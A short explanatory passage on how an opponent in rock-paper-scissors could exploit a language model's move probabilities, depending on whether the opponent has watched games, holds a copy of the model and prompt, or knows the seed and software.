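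How well an opponent could exploit a language model depends on what the opponent has access to. Suppose a model plays rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. An opponent who has seen enough games to notice this can always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a fifth. An opponent with a copy of the model and its prompt can learn the probabilities by running the copy, without watching any games. If the opponent also has the seed and the exact software, they may be able to reproduce every draw. A secret external random number generator would prevent this, but it wouldn't correct the probabilities if the model specified the wrong ones.
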